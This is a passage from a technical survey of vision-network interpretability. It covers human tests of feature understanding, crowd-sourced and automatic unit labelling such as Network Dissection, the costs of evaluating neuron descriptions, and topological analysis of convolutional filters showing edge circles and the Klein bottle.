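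Colin and colleagues compare the points above the baseline (they give 27 for the transformer), which reverses the ranking. But in the last row the two networks are almost level, with ResNet-50 very slightly ahead. That row is the better measure if people either recognise the feature or fall back on elimination. For ResNet-50, people would score 83% if they recognised the feature in 57.5% of trials and got 60% of the remaining 42.5% right by elimination (57.5 + 25.5). Since we don't know how participants combined the two strategies, we can't safely conclude from these scores which network is easier to understand.

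### What remains of the earlier results

The advantage of photographs over computed images holds up well. In 2020, a few participants had already told Borowski and colleagues that they sometimes worked by elimination, so the second experiment included displays without weak images. Participants still did better with photographs in those displays. The scores of 82% and 92% probably overstate how well people understood the features, but nobody measured the matching baseline for InceptionV1.

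The 2021 experiment avoids the problem because its participants saw no weakly activating images. It also included a group that saw no references and scored 60%, which shows how well people could do without any information about the unit.

The comparison of nine networks is more seriously affected. Baselines are known for only two of them, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, and these differ by 6.4 points, more than twice the difference between the two networks' original scores. Before the study, Zimmermann and colleagues had set ten points as a difference that would matter in practice, and the two corrected scores are still closer than that. For the other seven networks, a lower baseline could hide a modest gain from size or training data.

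Part of the sharp fall on harder trials may come from the loss of a shortcut. The weak photograph was less extreme in those trials too, so it was probably harder to rule out. This does not make the computed images look more helpful, because ruling out the weak photograph could only have raised the scores of the people who saw them, and those scores were still close to chance.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

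Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants cannot solve by ruling out a wrong option. In both, participants see an image computed with MACO, nine photographs that activate the feature strongly, and heatmaps estimating where the feature is active in each photograph. In one task, they then click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

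To score a click, the researchers make a heatmap of the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and *m* the share with a lower value than the heatmap's average. The score is

s = 0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is less than *m*, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise.

If *m* is 0.8, a click on a pixel that exceeds 95% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875, and a click on one that exceeds 40% scores 0.25. A click on an average pixel always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

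However, random clicking would not usually average 0.5. With *m* at 0.8, four clicks in five would land below the average and score a mean of 0.25, while the fifth would score about 0.75, which gives an overall mean of 0.35. Random clicking scores lowest when a feature is concentrated in a small area. This puts networks with concentrated features at a disadvantage, yet they tended to score highest. More seriously, the researchers report no control group that clicked without first seeing the feature. People may tend to click on the main object, and a similar habit was enough to score 63% in the 2021 experiment.

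Colin and colleagues assess descriptions by their plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how similar a description is to the parts of the nine photographs where the feature is most active. They measure this with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and unrelated pairs average 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

They tested six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with text. After quality checks, the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The click scores below are out of 100.

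| Network | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on both tasks, though it is about the same size as they are. Across the six networks, success at classifying or segmenting images did not significantly predict how well people understood the features. How concentrated the features were in the image did predict this, with a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click scores. With only six networks, it is hard to separate this property from others that vary with it.

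The size of the lead depends on the method used to estimate where a feature is active. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The descriptions are better evidence for ViT-B's lead over the foundation models, because ViT-B still had the highest plausibility of the five similarly sized networks when Colin and colleagues replaced CLIP with six other scoring networks.

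### Confidence and accuracy

People who inspect features can usually judge whether they are right only by how confident they feel. In the 2023 study, when the references were photographs, confident answers were more often correct for almost every network. When the references were computed images, this was true for two networks at most. Someone who looks only at computed images may therefore feel sure without being any more likely to be right.

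Participants also disagreed about whether computed images made sense. Borowski and colleagues asked them to rate, from −100 to 100, how intuitively such images explained the photographs that activated a unit most strongly. The ratings varied widely and averaged close to zero, although the researchers had chosen units that were supposed to be easy to interpret. After taking part in the experiment, participants gave noticeably higher ratings for only one of the three units.

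In the 2026 description task, participants' confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 had the lowest click score and agreement. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable ones. The plausibility score is only an estimate, since CLIP could give a low rating to a good description of an unusual pattern. But agreement doesn't depend on CLIP, and when people confidently describe the same feature differently, most of them are probably wrong or incomplete.

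### What this means for convolutional units

Colin and colleagues ran the click and description tasks on vision transformers, not convolutional networks. They used sparse autoencoders to separate the mixed features in each network's final representation, and tested people on these features rather than on single units. They chose features that mattered to the network's classifications, whereas the 2023 study drew units at random from many layers. A click score of 86 for ViT-B therefore does not directly measure how well people understand a typical unit in ResNet-50 or InceptionV1.

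Only the elimination control applies directly to convolutional networks, because its participants judged units in ResNet-50, which is convolutional. A high forced-choice score for a convolutional unit is therefore weak evidence that people know what activates it. The poor link between confidence and accuracy in the description task is a reason for caution with convolutional units too, although that task did not test them.

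The new tasks might well be harder with single units, since no short description fits a polysemantic unit. Colin and colleagues also cite their own 2024 study of convolutional networks, which found that testing single units can hide differences between networks because some networks mix features more than others. The click task would be easy to adapt to convolutional units, because a unit's activation map already records where it responds and could replace the estimated heatmap.

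## Labelling units by crowd and by program: what inspection costs

To find out what all the units in a network detect, and how common each kind of unit is, somebody has to label them one by one. Testing whether people understand a sample of units isn't enough. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to label the units of two networks built like AlexNet. One network had learned to recognise 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet. The other had learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from a collection called Places, without being told which objects the photographs contained.

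### Sixty images for each unit

Zhou and colleagues first worked out which part of a photograph a unit responds to. From about 200,000 photographs, they took those that activated the unit most and covered a small patch of each in about 5,000 different places, much as Zeiler and Fergus had done with their grey square. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, a unit's activation could in principle depend on an area 195 pixels across, but the area that mattered averaged only 72 pixels across. They used these measurements to crop each photograph to the region that activated the unit.

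For every unit, a worker saw the 60 strongest of these cut-down images. The worker typed a name for what the images had in common, marked the ones that didn't fit, and assigned the name to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. Each set also contained three images that did not belong, and the worker had to mark all three before submitting. In each layer, about 60% of the units received a name that fitted more than 75% of their images.

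In the last layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units (55%) detected objects. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives counts for all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on the same 205 scenes. Three workers described each unit, and other workers judged whether the chosen description was valid.

| Layer | Units | Units with a valid description | Object detectors | Object detectors as a share of all units |
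|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 2 | 2% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 22 | 9% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 109 | 28% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 127 | 33% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 114 | 45% |

The last layer has fewer object detectors in this count than in the 2014 count, possibly because of the extra check. In both counts, about half of the layer's units detect objects, although the network was trained only to recognize scenes.

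The labels also show how common each kind of detector is, which Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson wanted to know. In 2014, the last layer of the scene network had 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the best clue to the type of scene (0.84) than with how often it appeared in photographs (0.54).

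### The hours it takes

Labelling units is feasible, but labelling the spatial filters that feed them takes far longer. The table is based on a person spending ten seconds on each item in VGG16. The last column covers three raters, to catch mistakes, and ten training runs, to find out which results recur.

| What the person looks at | Items | One rater, one network | Three raters, ten training runs |
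|---|---|---|---|
| Units in one of the widest layers | 512 | 1.4 hours | 43 hours |
| Spatial filters feeding those units | 262,144 | 728 hours | 21,845 hours |
| All units | 4,224 | 12 hours | 352 hours |
| All spatial filters | 1,634,496 | 4,540 hours | 136,208 hours |

Inspecting the spatial filters of that one layer would take one person 18 weeks at 40 hours a week. Ten seconds is also too short for the task Zhou and colleagues set, which involves 60 images per unit. At one second per image, a worker would need 70 hours to view the images for all of VGG16's units, not counting the time spent typing.

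Sampling saves most of this labour if the aim is an average score. Colin and colleagues collected judgements on 80 units of the vision transformer DINOv2 and tested how well smaller samples reproduced the overall score of 0.556. Samples of 30 units typically came within 0.014, and samples of 60 within 0.006. The second figure understates the error to expect in a much larger network, because 60 units are most of a group of 80. Judging by the spread for samples of ten, the error for 60 units there would be about 0.012. Covering more units worked better than measuring a few more carefully.

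Sampling is much worse at finding rare detectors. If only two of a layer's 512 units detect some pattern, a random sample of 100 will miss both about 65% of the time.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the worker who names a unit with a program. The program needs photographs in which people have already marked and named the contents. Bau and colleagues merged several such collections into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the photographs have labels for individual pixels. The program then deals with each unit in four steps:

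1. It runs all the photographs through the network and finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. It enlarges each activation map to the size of its photograph and keeps the area where the activation reaches the threshold. This area is the unit's mask.
3. It compares the masks with the labelled area of every concept and computes an overlap score, called intersection over union (IoU).
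4. It labels the unit with the highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The score for unit *k* and concept *c* is

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|,

where M is the unit's mask in a photograph, L is the area labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the photographs that have labels of the same type. Suppose that a unit's masks cover 10,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 6,000, and 2,000 pixels belong to both. The union has 14,000 pixels, so the score is 2,000/14,000 = 0.14, and the unit counts as a lamp detector.

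The cut-off of 0.04 is low. If masks and lamps cover equal areas, the unit passes when 7.7% of each overlaps with the other. The cut-off is still far above chance, since two unrelated areas that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025. But it can be impossible to reach for very common concepts. The masks cover roughly 0.5% of all pixels, so a colour that fills more than 12.5% of them can't score 0.04 even if every mask lies inside it. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the activation threshold in their 2017 paper, more units received general labels such as colours, and two units that had matched paintings and horses became detectors of "brown".

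The number of detectors therefore depends on settings that people choose. Bau and colleagues report that other IoU cut-offs change the number but not the ranking of networks. They ranked networks by how many different concepts had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This measure may favour large networks, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Widening the last layer of an AlexNet variant from 256 to 768 units produced many more detectors, although widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts.

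Because the program needs no human labellers, it can also repeat the whole count for new training runs. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from different random starts and found similar numbers of detectors. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson had worried that some findings would not hold up after retraining. These totals did hold up, but they could be similar even if the detected concepts differed between runs.

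Workers checked the program's labels by looking at 15 images for each unit that people had been able to describe, and judging whether the label fitted most of the images. They accepted 37% of the program's labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of the labels written by people. The program was much less reliable than people in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures often included no good word for what a unit detected.

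Network Dissection can't give a unit a label that isn't in Broden. Zhou and colleagues note that Broden has no label for the corner of a room, and that a unit that detects only the legs of wooden stools would score badly as a chair detector. For one unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the program chose "crosswalk". The method removes the need for people to inspect each new network, but it still depends on the people who marked the photographs and on the list of concepts they used.

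### Random mixtures of units

Labelling units assumes that a single unit is a sensible thing to label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned that assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by comparing single units with random directions. A random direction assigns a random weight to every unit in a layer, and its value is the weighted sum of their activations. For example, if a layer has two units with activations of 5 and 1, and their weights are 0.6 and −0.8, the value is 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.2.

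Szegedy and colleagues collected the images with the highest values for single units and for random directions, first in a network for handwritten digits and then in AlexNet. The top images had obvious things in common for random directions as well as for single units. For example, the top digits for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in the individual units. They based this on looking at rows of images and did not compute a score.

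Bau and colleagues tested the claim numerically by replacing the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet with 256 random mixtures of them, at right angles to one another. This rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, when it should have stayed about the same if single units were no better than random directions. Partial rotations reduced the number by less.

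In their 2017 paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, and the number of detectors fell in both. To check that rotation does not harm the network's performance, they also retrained the later layers of a scene network on ordinary and on rotated activations. Its accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with ordinary activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones.

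One of their examples helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues had seen no difference. The top images for one random mixture looked like those of a consistent head detector, so a viewer who saw only those images couldn't tell that the mixture overlapped with heads less well than a single unit did over the whole dataset. The top images were probably misleading because a few photographs activate one heavily weighted unit so strongly that they fill the top places, while the other 255 units influence the mixture's response everywhere else.

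The experiment shows that single units match nameable concepts better than random mixtures do, but a well-chosen mixture may match them better than either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemantic units as one of the main reasons for preferring directions to units. The curve detectors that Gorton found between the units of InceptionV1 are directions of this kind, and Network Dissection would miss them because it scores one unit at a time. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) acknowledges that the method depends on training to produce individual units that people can interpret.

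### A score without raters

A program can also estimate how easy a unit is to understand without identifying what it detects. Zimmermann and colleagues released the large set of human answers from the 2023 comparison of nine networks so that others could develop automatic measures. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced such a measure, the Machine Interpretability Score, which requires no new human answers and correlates well with the existing ones. A version of the work called *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* also reports a new experiment with people that supported the score's predictions.

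Researchers still use the score. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies it to convolutional networks, vision transformers, language models and 168 neurons recorded in the visual part of the brain. But the score is based on human answers to the forced-choice test, which people can partly solve by elimination, so a program that predicts those answers well may give a high score to a unit that nobody could describe.

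### Descriptions in words

Other programs write a description of each unit, so they are not limited to a fixed list of concepts. MILAN uses a small network trained to describe the images that activate a unit most, while Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate or edit images to test its ideas. All three produce fluent descriptions, but someone still has to check whether they are accurate.

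The usual way to check a unit's description is to show people the unit's top images and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the flaw in this check with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds to the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet".

| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | IoU |
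|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a unit responds to pets. The usual check measures how many of the images that activate the unit fit the label, and this share is as high for "animal" as for "pet". The share of images fitting the label that activate the unit is as high for "dog" as for "pet". Of the three measures, only the overlap score is higher for "pet" than for both other labels.

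Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any measure of descriptions. One test removes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels to make it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they tried passed, among them IoU and the ordinary correlation coefficient. Network Dissection scores its labels by IoU, so its score passes, but the check that Bau and colleagues used to validate those labels fails. The high acceptance rates for human labels in 2017 have the same weakness, because a vague label would have been easier to accept. Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient.

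### From $108,000 to $720

Computing a correlation requires knowing, for each photograph, whether the concept is present, including in the thousands that barely activate the unit. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid workers $0.06 for judging 15 images, or 0.4 cents per image. At that rate, having three workers judge each of 50,000 photographs would cost $600 to check one description of one unit.

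They reduced the cost in two ways. The first was to choose photographs selectively, because most concepts are rare and a small random sample may contain no examples. The image-and-text network SigLIP estimates which photographs show the concept, and the program is more likely to choose those for which this estimate and the unit's activation are most informative about the correlation. To avoid biasing the result, the program gives a tenth of the weight to a photograph that is ten times as likely to be chosen. This produced the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the ratings.

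The second was to allow for mistakes. Workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, which is disastrous for rare concepts. If 50 photographs in 50,000 show a lizard, one worker would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark some 6,500 others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the answers using Bayes' rule, starting from a prior probability that the concept is present. If the prior is 1% and two workers both say yes, the probability is

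0.01 × 0.87² / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) ≈ 0.31.

So even when two workers agree, they are probably wrong. With SigLIP's estimate as the prior instead, the number of ratings needed fell by a further factor of about five.

They then paid $720 to check 1,000 descriptions, written by five methods for 100 units in each of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Two workers judged 90 photographs for every description, for $0.72 per description. Without the two savings, which together reduced the cost by a factor of 150, the same study would have cost an estimated $108,000. Labelling every photograph three times would have cost about $600,000.

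The best method on both networks was Linear Explanations, which chooses from a fixed set of concepts. In ResNet-50, its descriptions had an average correlation with the units' activations of 0.18 or 0.21, depending on the prior. Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.16 or 0.17, and MAIA 0.12 or 0.13. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the methods based on language models concentrate on the top images and so produce descriptions that are too specific. MAIA also cost $65 to describe 100 ResNet-50 units, almost as much per unit as paying people to check a description.

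The lead of Linear Explanations is less certain than it looks, because the winning version learns from SigLIP, the network that helped select the photographs. SigLIP's estimates also served as the second prior. In ResNet-50, the lead over the next best method was 0.03 with that prior and 0.02 with the same 1% prior for every photograph. Each average had a standard error of about 0.01.

All the scores are low, which matters more for inspection. A correlation of 0.21 means the description accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Workers' mistakes may have lowered the figure, and one concept can't describe a polysemantic unit. In an automatic evaluation with SigLIP, Linear Explanations based on dataset labels scored 0.18 for ResNet-50 with one concept per unit and 0.29 with an average of more than four. Even so, a single name, which is what workers supplied in 2014, leaves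 out most of what these units do.

### Drawing what the description says

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a description of a unit by making new images from it. The program first sets aside units whose strong responses don't stand out from their usual ones. For each remaining unit, it takes the top 20 images, crops them to the active region and sorts them into groups. CLIP then matches each group with two concepts from a prepared list. An image generator draws pictures of each concept, and the program measures how often they activate the unit strongly.

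For one unit in ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of beards activated the unit 26% of the time and pictures of coats 98%, so the program rejected the beards. In ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86% for concepts the program chose this way, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method, using the same list. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because the program discards concepts that do badly on the measure used in the comparison.

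The new pictures can test a description because, unlike the top images, they were not used to come up with it. But the rate is the second share in the six-picture example, so "dog" gets a perfect score for a unit that responds to all pets. Ji and colleagues no longer need a worker to judge whether a description fits, but they still use a list of concepts that people prepared and two networks that learned from people's captions. A picture of a curly coat usually includes a dog, so somebody still has to look at the pictures to notice that the unit might be responding to the dog rather than the coat.

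## The shape and density of a filter set

People and programs can label a unit as a lamp detector, but most of the 3 × 3 spatial filters that feed it have no name, so finding out which kinds are common takes a different method. A gallery shows one picture per filter, usually in the order the network stores them. This order is arbitrary, because a programmer could shuffle a layer's units and rearrange the next layer's weights to match without changing the network's outputs. Two nearly identical filters may therefore appear at opposite ends of the page.

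A kind of filter is common if the distances between many filters of that kind are small. A layer with 64 input channels and 32 units has 2,048 spatial filters, which form 2,096,128 pairs. At one second each, a person could look at every filter in 34 minutes, but comparing every pair would take about 24 days without a break. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson therefore had a computer measure the distances, discard the filters in sparse regions and summarise the shape of the rest. They took this procedure from an earlier study of photographs.

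### Edges, stripes and the Klein bottle

Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2008), in *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*, studied which 3 × 3 patches are common in photographs. They used patches that other researchers had cut from 4,167 outdoor scenes. According to Ghrist's *Barcodes*, those researchers took 5,000 random patches from each photograph, kept the 20% with the highest contrast, and gave them all the same average brightness and contrast.

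Each patch then becomes a point on a seven-dimensional sphere. The points seem to cover the whole sphere, but very unevenly. Sheng (2026), in *From Natural Image Topology to TCNNs*, notes that about half of the patches lie within 26 degrees of a certain two-dimensional surface, in a region that takes up only about 9% of the sphere.

Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues found the dense regions by measuring the distance from each patch to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. A short distance means that the patch has many close neighbours. With *k* = 300, the densest 30% of the patches (Ghrist gives 25%) formed a single loop, which they called the primary circle. Every patch on the loop is an edge with a light side and a dark side, and the edge rotates through a full turn around the loop.

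Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson describe these patches with the formula

f(x, y) = x cos θ + y sin θ,

where x and y are −1, 0 or 1 and give a pixel's position relative to the centre. At θ = 0, every row is −1, 0, 1, the mirror image of the edge detector from the first section. The squares of the nine values add up to 6 at every angle, so dividing by √6 always gives a point of length 1. Two edges that differ by an angle α then lie 2 sin(α/2) apart, exactly as they would on an ordinary circle drawn on paper.

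With *k* = 15, which picks up finer variations in density, the computation found five loops instead of one. They come from the primary circle and two secondary circles, whose patches include stripes, such as a dark line between two light areas. The stripes are horizontal on one secondary circle and vertical on the other. Each secondary circle crosses the primary one at two points, and the secondary circles do not touch each other. The four crossing points cut the primary circle into four arcs and each secondary circle into two, for a total of eight. The number of independent loops in a connected figure is the number of arcs minus the number of crossing points plus one, so 8 − 4 + 1 = 5.

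Photographs also contain diagonal stripes and patterns halfway between an edge and a stripe. If t = x cos θ + y sin θ is a pixel's position along the direction θ, one can write all these patterns as

sin φ · t + cos φ · t²,

with the mean subtracted. The patch is an edge when φ is 90°, a stripe with a dark centre when φ is 0°, and a stripe with a light centre when φ is 180°. Two angles that varied independently would describe the surface of a doughnut. But reversing the direction changes the sign of t and leaves t² alone, so θ + 180° with −φ gives the same patch as θ with φ. This joins the surface to itself with a twist and produces a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside.

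The evidence for the whole surface is weaker than the evidence for the primary circle. Sheng gives *k* = 100 and the densest 10% as settings at which the computation detects a closed surface. Ghrist says that this result is more sensitive to the settings, and that the data suggest a Klein bottle once one has "suitably trimmed" them "with Occam's razor". *A topological analysis of high-contrast patches in natural images* found the same surface in other collections of images, with patches from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels, although the part of the data with this shape shrank as the patches grew. Ghrist also reports that when the camera was held at 45 degrees, the secondary circles still corresponded mainly to lines that were horizontal or vertical in the scene, so they do not simply come from the square grid of pixels.

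There is good reason to expect filters to have similar shapes. A filter responds most strongly to a patch proportional to itself, so *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* (2026) argues that patterns common in images should reappear in the filters a network learns from them.

### One hundred networks for handwritten digits

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson first looked for these shapes in networks trained on MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained 100 networks of the same design, each to an accuracy of about 99%. The first layer of each network has 64 filters, and since a greyscale image has one channel, each filter is a single 3 × 3 slice. The 100 networks therefore have 6,400 first-layer filters in total, each treated as a point with nine coordinates.

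After centring and normalising the filters, they measured the distance from each one to its 200th nearest neighbour. They kept the 30% with the shortest distances, which left 1,920 of the 6,400 filters.

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson then used Mapper to draw the remaining cloud as a graph. Mapper sorts the filters into overlapping bins using two coordinates from PCA. In each bin, it groups filters that are close together in all nine coordinates and draws each group as a dot. Because the bins overlap, a filter can belong to groups in two bins, and Mapper joins two dots with a line whenever they share a filter. For the MNIST filters, the dots formed a ring. Beside it, they printed averages of the filters, which were edges that turned steadily around the ring, as on the primary circle.

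They acknowledge that Mapper's graph may not have the same shape as the cloud, so they checked the ring with persistent homology. This computation joins any two points closer than a chosen distance, fills in every triangle whose corners are all joined, and counts the separate pieces and the unfilled loops. It then increases the distance gradually and records when each piece or loop appears and disappears. A barcode shows each lifetime as a bar. Long bars are likely to represent real features of the cloud, and short ones are usually noise.

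For example, if twelve edge filters are spaced 30 degrees apart on the primary circle, neighbours lie 2 sin 15° ≈ 0.52 apart. Below this distance there are twelve separate pieces. At 0.52 the points join into a ring, forming a loop that lasts until the distance reaches 2 sin 60° ≈ 1.73, when filters 120 degrees apart are joined and their triangles fill the ring. The loop's bar therefore runs from 0.52 to 1.73.

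The barcode of the MNIST filters had one long bar for a loop and one for a connected piece, which supports the ring in the Mapper graph. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found the circle again in networks with only one convolutional layer and in networks with 256 first-layer filters. They call the circle "very weak" in the second layer, while their companion paper says that the barcodes did not confirm a loop there.

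### Photographs in grey and in colour

The result was less tidy for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained 100 networks on greyscale versions of the photographs, and the first-layer filters formed five clusters with no clear primary circle. They also trained 48 networks without a second convolutional layer. The first-layer filters in these networks also formed five clusters, but not the same five, and only these networks had clusters of horizontal and vertical lines.

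The primary circle appeared in the second layer of the grey networks. Clear barcodes required the filters of all 100 networks, but Mapper also showed the circle, along with some weaker structures, using only the 2,048 second-layer filters of a single network. According to the companion paper, this layer also contains a bullseye pattern, a centre that contrasts with everything around it, which does not lie on the Klein bottle.

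Colour photographs gave results closer to those for natural image patches. Sixty networks produced 11,520 first-layer spatial filters, counting the red, green and blue slices separately. The densest of these formed the primary circle, and all three circles appeared with a looser density threshold. The filters for each colour also formed a primary circle when analysed alone.

In another 82 colour networks, without max-pooling, the filters formed two circles that crossed twice, a structure nobody had seen in photographs. The fainter one was the primary circle, and the stronger one was a new loop that combined edges, lines and less regular patterns. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson did not have to know about the new loop to find it, which is an advantage over testing for a list of known patterns.

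### The layers of VGG16

A single trained copy of VGG16 has enough spatial filters to analyze on its own, so Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson used only one. They kept the densest 40% of the filters in layer 2 and 30% in the later layers. The table combines the descriptions in the two 2018 papers.

| Layer | Spatial filters kept (approx.) | Shapes and patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Too few filters (192) for a clear result |
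| 2 | 1,640 | Primary circle |
| 3 | 2,460 | Primary circle |
| 4 | 4,920 | Primary circle, with patterns from the secondary circles |
| 5 | 9,830 | Primary circle, with patterns that have no place on the Klein bottle |
| 6 | 19,660 | As in layer 5 |
| 7 | 19,660 | Primary circle |
| 8 | 39,320 | As in layer 5 |
| 9 and 10 | 78,640 each | Primary circle |
| 11 and 12 | 78,640 each | As in layer 5 |
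| 13 | 78,640 | A different circle is strongest |

The unfamiliar patterns in the later layers include bullseyes and crossing lines. The circle in layer 13 resembles the new loop from the colour networks without max-pooling. In VGG19, a deeper version of the network, the same circle is already the strongest pattern in layer 5, so it is not specific to one depth.

Edges are still the most common pattern this late in the network, which someone looking through 262,144 slices could hardly have discovered. But the shapes of the slices don't show how abstract a feature is, because what a slice detects in a photograph depends on the earlier unit that feeds it. A plain edge slice applied to a dog-snout detector can belong to a more abstract feature than a bullseye applied to brightness. The companion paper's claim that the result "demonstrates with precision how the higher layers encode higher layers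 of abstraction" therefore does not follow from the shapes.

### Putting the circle to use

If the primary circle captures something useful about images, building it into a network should help. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson tested this by training networks on MNIST and then asking them to read SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. In one version, they fixed the first-layer filters at evenly spaced points on the primary circle and trained only the later layers. All versions reached about 99% on MNIST, but their accuracy on 26,032 images from SVHN was very different:

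| First layer | Accuracy on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Fixed on the primary circle | 28% |
| Fixed at random values | 12% |
| Trained as usual | 11% |

Each figure is an average of three runs. Guessing would be right 10% of the time if the ten digits were equally common, so the ordinary network had learned almost nothing that carried over to house numbers. In the companion paper, Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson kept the network's own filters and gave it the responses of edge filters at 16 angles as extra input. Accuracy on SVHN rose from roughly 10% to 22%, which they call a substantial improvement but still not acceptable.

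Extra edge features also sped up training by a factor of 2 on MNIST and 3.5 on SVHN. Features from the Klein bottle helped less than those from the primary circle, and random ones helped least.

The random filters are a useful control because they show that fixing the first layer isn't enough by itself. They do not show whether the gain comes from the circle or from simpler properties of its filters. Every filter on the primary circle has weights that add up to zero, so it ignores uniform brightness, while random weights usually do not add up to zero. House numbers vary in lighting much more than scanned digits do, so ignoring uniform brightness could account for part of the gain. A fixed set of other zero-sum filters, such as stripes, would have tested this. The experiment also provides little evidence about density, since people knew that edge detectors were useful long before anyone counted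 them.

### Many networks and separate channels

Pooling the filters of 100 networks prevents an oddity of one training run from dominating the cloud. But a shape in the pooled cloud need not exist in any single network. If each network learned edges at only four angles, and those angles varied at random from run to run, the pooled filters could still form a complete circle. For the first layer of the MNIST networks, the pooled cloud is the only evidence of a circle. The single grey CIFAR-10 network and VGG16 are better evidence that one network can contain a circle.

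Treating the input channels separately also hides how a filter's slices relate to each other. A black-and-white edge filter has the same edge in its red, green and blue slices. A filter that detects an edge between yellow and blue might have that edge in red and green, and its mirror image in blue. Once separated, all six slices lie on the primary circle, and the cloud doesn't show which three belong to the same filter. This hides the difference between black-and-white and colour filters, which was the first thing viewers noticed in AlexNet and was later found in other networks.

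The analysis works even less well on patches of plain colour. The weights within each slice are nearly equal, so after centring and normalising, it classifies these filters by small differences between weights instead of by colour.

### What the density threshold removes

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson did not use one threshold throughout. These are some of their settings:

| Filters | *k* | Share kept | Reported shape |
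|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | 200 | 30% | One circle |
| MNIST, second layer | 10 | 10% | One very weak circle |
| Grey CIFAR-10, first layer | 200 | 50% | Five clusters |
| Grey CIFAR-10, second layer, 100 networks | 15 | 10% | One circle |
| Grey CIFAR-10, second layer, one network | 75 | 37% | One circle and weaker structures |
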